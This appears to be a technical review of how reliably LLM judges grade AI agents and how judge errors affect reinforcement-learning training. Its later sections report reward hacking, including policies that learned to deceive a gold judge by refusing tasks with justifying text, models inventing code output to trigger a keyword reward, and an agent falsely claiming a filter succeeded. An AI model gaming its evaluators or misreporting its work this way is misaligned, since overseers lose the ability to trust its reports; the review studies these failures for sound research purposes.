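Even with an identical prompt, a judge can give a different verdict the second time. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the same judges assess the same computer-use runs twice, with some randomness in the sampling, and 6 to 9% of the verdicts changed. Overall accuracy stayed about the same because the changes cancelled out, but in training each changed verdict changes the reward for that run.

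The wording of the prompt can make a judge stricter or more lenient. In *CUARewardBench*, a prompt that also asked about redundant steps and the first error raised the precision of Qwen2.5-VL-32B from 70.9% to 80.0%. The model's negative predictive value fell from 76.1% to 71.7% because it rejected more successful runs over minor flaws.

### Web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first large test of judges for web agents. It collected 1,302 runs by four language-model agents, on tasks that ranged from online shopping to business software. For each run, six experts labelled whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it repeated itself without making progress. When a second expert labelled a sample of the runs, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

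None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. The best was GPT-4o, which read the agent's reasoning and actions along with a text outline of the final page. Its precision was 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it judged successful had failed, and its recall was 83.1%. Side effects were far harder to detect, and GPT-4o mini was right only about 7% of the time when it reported one.

The benchmarks' own rule-based checks made the opposite mistake of rejecting successful runs. They recognised only 55.9% of them, although their precision, at 83.8%, was higher than any judge's. For example, one task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the park's name by itself, so it would reject a correct answer that named Acadia National Park in a full sentence.

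Programmed checks are not always a reliable standard for measuring a judge's accuracy. *SeekJudge* (2026) compared rule-based checks with a judge built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on about 1,000 computer-use runs. The two methods disagreed on 71 runs, and people who re-examined those runs without knowing which method gave which verdict sided with the judge more often. This comparison cannot reveal runs that both methods got wrong.

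The judges in AgentRewardBench are now several generations old. In November 2026, Subramanian tested newer judges on 292 of the benchmark's runs, of which 32% were successful. Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.5 had precision between 77% and 89% but recall of only 35% to 65%, so they missed at least a third of the successful runs. The older judges had instead accepted too many failures.

Some of this strictness may come from the input. The judges received no screenshots, and the software shortened both the final page and the agent's reasoning, which may have removed the evidence of success. They still ranked the runs well, with AUROC between 0.87 and 0.93, so a lower cut-off would recover some of the missed successes but reduce precision.

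Raising the cut-off to improve precision can sharply reduce recall. Kev-4B, a small model that returns a probability without writing anything, had 65.3% precision and 88.0% recall at the standard cut-off. Kev-4B's recall fell to 29.3% when Subramanian raised the cut-off until its precision matched the 81.8% that GPT-5.6 achieved with reasoning.

The newer judges were still poor at detecting side effects. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 27 to 34% for side effects, compared with 84 to 90% for repetition. The side-effect scores are rough estimates because only 19 of the runs had side effects. An agent trained on such a judge's verdicts could learn to complete the task while causing damage that the reward does not reflect.

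### Computer-use agents

Sun and colleagues built a broader test from 1,019 runs on websites, phones, Ubuntu and Windows, some of them 100 steps long. Three people labelled each run independently, and two senior reviewers examined the runs where the labels differed. The judges saw the agent's reasoning, its actions and the last five screenshots.

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate of 27 judges, at 89.7%. It accepted 91.1% of the successful runs and rejected 88.9% of the failed ones. Since 43% of the runs were successful, its precision (the share of accepted runs that were successful) was about 86%. If an agent succeeded in only one run out of ten, the same error rates would give a precision of about 48%.

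The researchers also selected 284 difficult runs, mostly ones that had divided the human labellers. On these, the best judge scored 69.7% and the average judge scored 52%. Because 70% of these runs had failed, rejecting all of them would have done just as well as the best judge. On the full set, the most common mistake was accepting an incomplete task, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors.

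Sun and colleagues attribute this leniency to judges relying on the agent's own account. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts and lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while using different screenshots changed accuracy by less than half a point. But removing only the reasoning lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points, so most of the loss came from removing the record of what the agent did, not its claims about what it had achieved.

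Judges were also poor at grading the quality of successful runs. The best judge had an average AUC (a similar measure of ordering) of only 0.67 when rating efficiency and how closely the actions matched the instruction. A judge that can usually tell success from failure may therefore provide little guidance once the agent succeeds most of the time.

A majority vote among the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best single judge, since the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *CUARewardBench* used three combinations of model and prompt to judge 272 desktop runs and kept only unanimous verdicts. This raised precision to 89.8% and negative predictive value to 93.3%, compared with 82.9% and 77.6% for the single judge with the highest precision. But the published rates imply that about a third of the runs received no verdict, and these were probably the more difficult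 ones.

Cost also limits which judges researchers can use. Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest training run needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 with Opus 4.8. They trained a smaller judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, that would cost about $68 for the same number. It scored 86.1% on the full set and 60.2% on the difficult runs, so the cheaper judge loses much more accuracy on the difficult runs, where accuracy was already lowest.

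### Robots and video

A model judging a robot has to work from video. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings from 14 types of robot. Each model received an instruction and a video of the whole attempt, then scored the final state from 1 (no progress) to 5 (a perfect result). People checked every reference score.

Most existing robot recordings show successes, so the researchers had to make failures from them. They cut some videos short and paired others with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when paired with the instruction to clean the pot. Another 1,000 recordings came from RoboArena, a collection of real attempts, including natural failures, that people had already scored.

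The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the reference score. If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

| Model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
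| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The researchers trained the two RoboReward models on about 45,000 examples from the same sources, which gave the models an advantage, although the tasks in the test were new to them. The general-purpose models in the table all did worse on RoboArena than on the benchmark as a whole. This may be because natural failures are harder to recognise than constructed ones, as with the logs of language-model teams, or because RoboArena uses only one type of robot.

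Averages hide large differences between settings. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.395 on one set of recordings and 1.491 on another. A laboratory planning to train one robot on one task therefore needs to test the judge on its own recordings.

*D&A* (2026) attributes some errors to confirmation bias, in which a model assumes the attempt will succeed and reports progress that did not happen. In its method, the model writes a description of the events in the video and a definition of complete success before assigning a score. Without additional training, this method matched or outperformed models trained specifically to score robot videos.

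### Calibration on a small set

Expert labels are expensive, but a judge tuned on only a few of them can appear more accurate than it is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompt to bring its ratings closer to the reference scores. The judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but on only 51.9% of all 54 directories with the same prompt.

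The 54 appear to include the 15. If so, and if the judge again matched 12 of those 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Tuning probably explains much of the drop, because the optimiser could keep any change that happened to suit those 15 directories. Even without tuning, 15 items would be too few for a precise estimate, since a result of 12 out of 15 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

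The reference scores may also be wrong. Senior engineers scored only 15 of the 54 cases. A language model scored the other 39, after being tuned on the engineers' scores until it came within 0.3 points of them on average. Most of the reference scores therefore depend on the same small sample as the judge.

A judge's accuracy has to be measured on a test set separate from the calibration set used to choose its prompt. Measuring an agreement rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 test items, while measuring it to within ten points takes about 60. Wahi notes that with four to eight held-out cases, a single case changes the result by 12 to 25 points. The test items also have to resemble the work the judge will grade, because a larger sample doesn't correct for unrepresentative items.

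### Is a written explanation evidence that the score is right?

A judge's explanation is faithful if it describes what led to the verdict. There is good reason to doubt that it always does, because if the output format puts the score first, the model has already produced the score when it starts to write its reasons. In Wahi's study, asking for the reasons first increased exact matches from 23 to 28 out of 54 with the same rubric. The original prompt had matched 25.

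Reasons given before a verdict can still omit what decided it. When Haiku 5.5 changes its verdict because two answers have swapped places and is asked to explain the new verdict, it would probably describe some merit of the answer it chose.

Explanations can also be false. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge's explanation repeated the claim. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

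A judge can also describe work accurately and still score it badly. Wahi's judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error. It noticed the error handling but praised it as "defensive". *CUARewardBench* reports the opposite mistake, in which a judge correctly observed that an agent had changed a decimal separator to a comma, but then reasoned its way to wrongly rejecting the run. The paper attributes 19 of the 53 mistakes it analyses to errors of reasoning.

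An explanation is useful mainly because it contains claims that someone can check. If the judge's stated reason for accepting a run is that the agent applied a filter, a person or a program can check whether it did. Researchers can also test whether the stated reason mattered by removing the evidence it mentions and asking the judge again. If the judge cites a confirmation page in the last screenshot but gives the same verdict without that screenshot, the page probably did not decide the verdict. An explanation adds little support to the score if nobody has checked it in either of these ways.

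### From stored runs to new ones

All of these accuracy figures come from stored runs, but the agent changes during training. As the earlier table shows, this changes the mix of the judge's errors even if its error rates stay the same. A judge that is wrong about 10% of successes and 10% of failures makes 100 errors in 1,000 runs. When the agent succeeds in 2% of runs, 98 of those errors are false positives, but when it succeeds in 90%, 90 are false negatives.

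The error rates can also change from agent to agent. The table shows the success rates that Lù and colleagues report for four agents on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks in their collection.

| Agent | According to experts | According to the GPT-4o judge | According to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
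| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overestimated Llama's success rate by 5 percentage points and Qwen's by 19. It also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, as the rules did, but the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The percentages imply fewer than 80 runs per agent, so small differences mean little, but 19 points is about 15 runs. A judge this much more lenient towards one agent than another may also treat early and late versions of the same agent differently.

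Stored benchmarks tend to cover the beginning and end of training least well. *CUARewardBench* left out tasks that none or almost all of its agents could do. The Youtu-Agent Team lists performance across training stages as an open question for its unanimous method.

Accuracy on stored runs still has some predictive value. Lee and colleagues trained simulated robots with several versions of one reward model and found a correlation of 0.83 between the reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings and the robots' final performance. They also trained a real robot arm on two tasks, starting from a policy that rarely succeeded:

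| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model produced the better robot on both tasks, although each figure comes from only 20 trials. *SeekJudge* presents a judge for computer-use agents that did well on stored runs. When used as the training reward, the judge matched or surpassed the benchmark's own rules on test tasks.

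Checking the judge on new runs from the agent it scores is more informative. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) had Qwen3-VL-Plus attempt 500 tasks and asked experts to check the verdicts of two judges. The verdicts of one judge, ZeroGUI, matched the experts' 76.6% of the time. Such a result applies only to the agent as it was when tested, so a long training run requires new labels as the agent changes.

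When successes are rare, a random sample is an inefficient way to collect those labels. With a 2% success rate and the 90% judge from the first table, 250 random runs would include only about 29 that the judge accepted, too few to measure its precision well. Labelling extra accepted runs solves this, but people also need to label some rejected runs to find the successes that the judge missed.

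## Which errors can a learning agent tolerate?

A critic can misjudge thousands of runs and still train a good agent, provided that its mistakes follow no pattern the agent can learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer was right. A judge that rejects one success in ten by chance makes random errors, while one that rejects every success described in French makes systematic errors, because the agent's behaviour triggers them. Random errors largely cancel out over many runs, but a systematic error pushes the agent in the same wrong direction each time, and the agent can learn to trigger or avoid it.

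### Votes and shared mistakes

A majority vote removes some random errors. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The vote raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. If the three judges always make the same mistakes, accuracy stays at 70%.

Real judges fall in between. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models on about 1,000 items and found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of any two. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

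9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. With a correlation of 0.391 between judges' errors, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391).

### What random errors cost

A judge that makes random errors can still give successes more reward than failures on average. The difference is

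J = share of successes accepted − share of failures accepted

A judge that correctly classifies 90% of successes and 90% of failures rewards a success with probability 0.9 and a failure with probability 0.1, so J is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Even when successes are so rare that most rewards go to failures, each success is nine times as likely to be rewarded as each failure, so the agent can learn the difference from enough runs.

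Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled GRPO mathematically in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model, an agent improves if J is above 0, stays the same at 0 and gets worse below it. As long as J is positive, noise affects how long training takes but not its final result. When they corrupted the test results while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python, the change from improvement to decline occurred at J = 0, as predicted.

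Real training stops at some point, so slower learning usually means a weaker agent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists the final scores from these experiments. The model reached 20.8 with correct rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

Other experiments found smaller losses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems. Its average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the noise-free result at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. In another study in the survey, a Qwen model reached 72.0% with the rewards flipped on 40% of mathematics questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. A Llama model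 in the same study collapsed when 30% were flipped.

Qwen models may make reward noise look more harmless than it is. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, and some suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

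### Rewards from image-text similarity

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found that a critic's false positives can leave an agent worse off than having no critic. Their critics compare the agent's behaviour with an instruction such as "climb down the middle ladder", without reasoning or writing. They use CLIP, a model that converts images and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings. The reward is the cosine similarity of the behaviour's embedding and the instruction's, which is high when the two point in nearly the same direction. One critic, Pixl2R, uses only the current frame, and the other, ELLM-, uses the change over a stretch of play.

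The agents were small networks that learned with PPO in three sparse-reward games. One agent used DEIR, a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar observations. Averaged over the games, agents with Pixl2R scored 49% below the DEIR agent, and agents with ELLM- scored 41% below it. Plain PPO, with neither a critic nor a curiosity bonus, scored only 28% below it.

The researchers trace the false positives to two weaknesses of embedding similarity. The first, which they call state entanglement, is that similarity reflects wording more than outcomes, so "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" look alike even though they lead to very different states. The second, composition insensitivity, is that similarity misses incomplete or misordered work. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn the reward just for picking up the tool. The similarity scores stayed high when the researchers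 reversed videos, negated instructions, swapped two steps or removed one.

During training in Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, ropes and traps, agents collected reward for falling off cliffs. Tests on stored examples had shown little sign of such problems. In Crafter, a survival game, both critics had a precision of about 98% on test pairs, but the agents trained with them scored only about half as high as the curious agent.

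To compare the two kinds of error, Huang and colleagues replaced CLIP with a program that could read the game's internal state. One version withheld the reward at x% of the subgoals. The other gave every correct reward but added a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. The false rewards lowered the score more than the missing ones did. But x% of the subgoals and x% of the map are different amounts of error, so the test does not compare one false positive with one false negative.

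A further test covered three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Agents with a curiosity bonus always reached the exit. Adding a simulated critic that rewarded them for being near a target, even while falling past it, lowered their success rate to 73%. A critic that rewarded them for completing instructions in any order lowered it to 17%, because they kept heading for the last door without fetching the key. The researchers treat curiosity alone as the case where a critic misses every success, and conclude that false positives are worse than missed successes.

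Without the curiosity bonus, however, the agent failed when rewards were missing. PPO always succeeded with a perfect critic but never without a critic. False negatives therefore did little harm in this game only because the curiosity bonus also led the agent to explore.

The theoretical argument treats the critic's reward as a forecast, h(s), of how much reward the agent can still earn from state s. The forecast is pessimistic if at least one action always backs it up:

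h(s) ≤ max over actions of ( r + γ × expected h of the next state )

An earlier theorem shows that the harm from a bad forecast, h, is at most the sum of two terms. One grows when h undervalues states on the best route, and the other grows when h overvalues states that the agent visits. If h is pessimistic, the overvaluation term cannot be positive. A single overestimate removes this guarantee, and the harm can compound because an agent that seeks out overvalued states may encounter more of them.

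The argument assumes that reaching certain states shows an instruction is complete. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the argument lacks a rigorous basis for critics that judge a whole stretch of behaviour. The argument also compares upper limits on the harm rather than the harm itself. A critic that always returns 0 is perfectly pessimistic, but an agent learns nothing from it.

### A stricter reward, with mixed results

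The researchers' fix, BiMI, gives a reward only once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a high threshold. They calibrate the threshold on correct examples, aiming to recognise at least 90% of them. The software also subtracts p from the reward, where p is the share of steps in the previous round of training on which that instruction passed. If "climb the ladder" passed on 40% of steps, the reward for completing it is 1 − 0.4, or 0.6.

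| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain PPO) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R, one-time reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Pixl2R, one-time reward with discount | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| The same, with curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
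| ELLM-, one-time reward | 0.151 | 29.7 | 11.1 |
| ELLM-, one-time reward with discount | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| The same, with curiosity | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The full repair helped most in Minigrid, where the agent has to visit objects in a set order. In Crafter, it lowered the scores of Pixl2R by 15% and ELLM- by 12%. Agents there must drink water repeatedly to survive, and the discount penalises this repetition. Even the best combination with a critic scored below plain PPO in Crafter, partly because a fixed list of instructions doesn't help when a zombie attacks. Montezuma's Revenge was the only environment where adding a repaired critic improved much on curiosity alone.

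### Judges that reason in text

These results concern embedding similarity. A model that reasons in text should be much less likely to overlook a "not" or a missing step, but it can still reward failures. Lee and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks although the robot was still holding the toy monkey above the towel. In another run, it gave only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened the drawer.

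In *ZeroGUI*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the same question for a judge that writes text. They trained a computer-use agent on verdicts from Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which describes each screenshot in writing before deciding. They varied what the judge received and how many of its answers had to agree.

| Input and voting rule | Precision | Recall | Agent's success after training |
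|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots and the agent's own text | 44.3% | 74.5% | 24.0% |
| Screenshots only | 53.7% | 61.7% | 25.6% |
| Screenshots only, four answers must all accept | 61.5% | 51.1% | 27.2% |

The agent improved as precision rose, even though recall fell. This supports Huang and colleagues' view, but the differences are small and come from one agent on tasks in three applications.

The table also shows how much the judge's answers repeat one another. If each answer had independently accepted 61.7% of the successes, all four would have accepted only 14% of them, but all four accepted 51%.

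A strict threshold has also been useful in robotics. In *VLAW* (2026), a video judge that answered yes or no accepted too many failed runs. Accepting a run only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in a sample of 40 runs.

### Errors that an agent can learn

Egashira and colleagues showed that the pattern of a checker's errors can matter more than their number. They trained language models on long sums of decimals, where software can always identify the right answer. With a correct checker, the models' success rate rose from about 20% to 90%. The researchers then gave the checker one fault at a time.

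| Fault in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Flips some verdicts at random | Slower, with a similar final result in most cases |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower, with a similar final result |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Much slower |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stops improving early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
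| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses |

The models could learn to avoid false negatives. When the checker rejected English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. With false positives, almost every answer soon earned the reward, so the models had no more incentive to improve.

The two keywords had different effects because models paired them with different ways of answering. Gupta and Joshi report that models that began with "Certainly" still worked through the sum, and success levelled off at 64.3%. Models that used "python" wrote code and invented its output, and success fell to 0.6%. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain a trigger. A trigger with a negative conditional advantage leads to collapse if it is common, but usually fades away if it is rare, because correct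 answers seldom contain it.

The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it ended up worse.

This helps explain why a real judge's errors can do more damage than the same number of random ones. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Random errors at the same rate would leave J well above 0.

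### When false negatives do more harm

Missed successes matter most when a checker makes few other mistakes. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a reference almost never accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a right one written in an unexpected form. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of about 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and that differences in language, formatting and notation were the most common causes of these errors. It uses a small language model to recheck only the rejected answers. Correcting these false negatives raised the trained model's average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

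The agent's success rate also matters, even if all errors are random. In Rad and colleagues' model, the speed of learning at a given success rate is proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The table applies this formula to two judges, both with a J of 0.9, and gives the speed of learning as a share of the speed with a perfect judge.

| Runs that succeed | Judge accepts 10% of failures and every success | Judge rejects 10% of successes and every failure |
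|---|---|---|
| 2% | 39% | 95% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 94% | 69% |

When success is rare, false positives add noise to nearly every comparison, while false negatives affect only a few runs. When success is common, the reverse is true. The model also predicts that false negatives slow the end of training. Late in training, running ten times as long cuts the failure rate to about a hundredth without false negatives, but only to a tenth with them.

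Both views are right under different conditions. False positives are more dangerous than false negatives when successes are rare, when the agent can learn to trigger false positives, or when a curiosity bonus makes up for missed rewards. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for models that reward individual reasoning steps, where false positives steer training towards flawed reasoning and false negatives mainly slow exploration.

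False negatives do more harm when the agent already succeeds often, or when they remove nearly all of its reward. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, an agent can't learn that subject from it. For agents that operate graphical interfaces, *OS-Themis* (2026) recommends ensuring that recall is high enough for steady learning before trading some of it for precision.

### Correcting the reward with trusted checks

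Occasionally using a trusted checker can limit the damage. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the correct checker at one step in ten turned most early plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

If researchers know a judge's error rates, they can also correct its rewards on average:

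corrected reward = ( judge's reward − share of failures accepted ) / J

With a judge that is right 90% of the time, the corrected reward is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, for an accepted run and −0.125 for a rejected one. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) tested a noise correction with PPO. The correction improved the score in all six comparisons with the raw reward, by 0.014 to 0.085 from starting values between 0.13 and 0.42.

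With the same pair of error rates for every run, this formula only rescales the reward and adds a constant, so some of the gain may come from larger updates. Egashira and colleagues describe a similar correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. If the software applied the correction before GRPO normalised the rewards, the normalisation would cancel it. The correction also cannot remove a systematic error, because every accepted run gets the same corrected reward, regardless of why it was accepted.

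### A reward that changes during training

A critic can also destabilise training if it changes while the agent is learning. Randomly sampling the critic's answers may give the same run different rewards on different occasions, but the average reward stays the same, so the variation acts like random error. Retraining the critic or rewriting its prompt changes the average itself, so the agent may lose reward for behaviour it has just learned.

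*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on teams that learned with QMIX. A small language model turned an instruction such as "avoid collisions and focus on global coverage" into weights for five features of the team's behaviour. The weighted sum was the potential for reward shaping. In the least stable version, the software requested new weights before every episode, so the weights varied with both revised instructions and random sampling.

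QMIX learns from a replay buffer, which here held 5,000 episodes of past experience. Each stored reward came from the weights in use at the time, so the agents trained on a mix of inconsistent rewards. To remedy this, the researchers tried either freezing the weights for long phases of training or smoothing them, so that each new weight was 20% of the model's latest answer and 80% of the previous weight.

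| Task | No shaping | New weights every episode | Frozen in phases | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks | 74.4% | 15.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Foraging | 0.1% | 95.0% | Over 94% | 95.9% |
| StarCraft combat | 98.8% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

Changing the weights ruined the performance of a team that could already learn the landmark task. In foraging, where the team almost never succeeded without guidance, even unstable guidance was far better than none.

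The size of the collapse is hard to explain, because the shaping reward was only about 5% as large as the environment reward. With VDN in place of QMIX, success on the landmark task fell only from 80.0% to 75.2%, well within the variation between runs. The collapse may therefore depend heavily on the learning algorithm.

Smoothing also seems to work differently from freezing. When each new answer contributes 20% to the weights, they follow a lasting change almost completely within 20 episodes, which is far too fast to keep a 5,000-episode buffer consistent. Smoothing probably helped mainly by filtering out sampling noise, since it reduces independent random variation to about a third. The results were also sensitive to the share given to each new answer. In single trial runs, final success was 86.0% with a share of 20%, but 42.0% with 10% and 57.5% with 30%.

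Recalculating the stored rewards whenever the critic changes, as RL-VLM-F does, would address the inconsistency in the buffer more directly. Keddouri and colleagues did not test this, and their learner stored only finished rewards.

Other remedies keep the critic's standard of comparison steady. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains a reward model to tell a teacher's answers from a student's. If the reward model trains only on the student's latest answers, it can forget earlier mistakes that the student can still make, so the method mixes in a pool of recent comparisons. *RRC* (2026) rewards an answer according to how many reference answers it beats. It takes the references from a fixed policy, because references from the current policy would change the standard with every update. However, once the agent beats every fixed reference, all of its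 answers earn the same reward.

None of these remedies keeps a critic accurate as the agent improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when the answers came from stronger models. Because it accepted the other 83%, J could be at most 0.17 even if it accepted every right answer. This measurement was made outside reinforcement learning, so it does not show whether a critic loses accuracy as quickly in a training run.

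## What happens when an agent is optimised hard against an LLM judge?

If an agent is trained against an LLM judge for long enough, its score from the judge can keep rising while its score on a gold check stalls or falls. This reward hacking looks like success to anyone who watches only the judge's score.

### The score rises and the quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made early measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained language models on the smaller models' scores. As training continued, the large model's score, called the gold score, first rose and then fell.

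They measured how far training had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy. This is 0 if every answer is as likely as before, and it grows as the probabilities change. If d is its square root, the gain in the gold score is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the smaller reward model. The gain is largest at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the gold score peaks at a d of about 4.5 and is back where it started at about 12.2. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peak was later and higher. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, extended this kind of law to include the amount of preference data. Their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

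Prompted judges show the same pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should include. A judge decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold check.

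Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini, science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15 to 21% throughout |
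| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19 to 28% throughout |

GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on most medical criteria before training, but by the end of training about two-thirds of its new credits were wrong. Training reinforces answers that the judge credits, so the judge's mistakes are far more common among new credits than in a random sample. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with GPT-4o mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge was still improving when training ended.

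The judges wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, credited points that an answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, but GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the other judge.

### When the rubric or the gold check is at fault

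A more accurate judge cannot make up for a poor rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

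The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. As training went on, the answers became longer and contained more false claims. The researchers did not test whether a rubric with more penalties would have prevented this.

The gold check can fail too, especially if it is another language model. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. After training, both types agreed with the gold judge about equally well on stored answers.

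Policies trained with the judges that did not reason soon scored worse with the gold judge, even as their reward kept rising. Policies trained with the reasoning judges scored very highly, but the researchers read the answers and found that these policies had learned to deceive the gold judge. They refused the task and added text that made the refusal look justified. This worked even though the gold judge's prompt included a rule against answers written to manipulate the score.

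The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1. On a creative-writing benchmark graded by GPT-4.1, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters won about 90% of its comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models. From the scores alone, the researchers would have concluded that reasoning judges had solved the problem.

### Which flaw does the agent find first?

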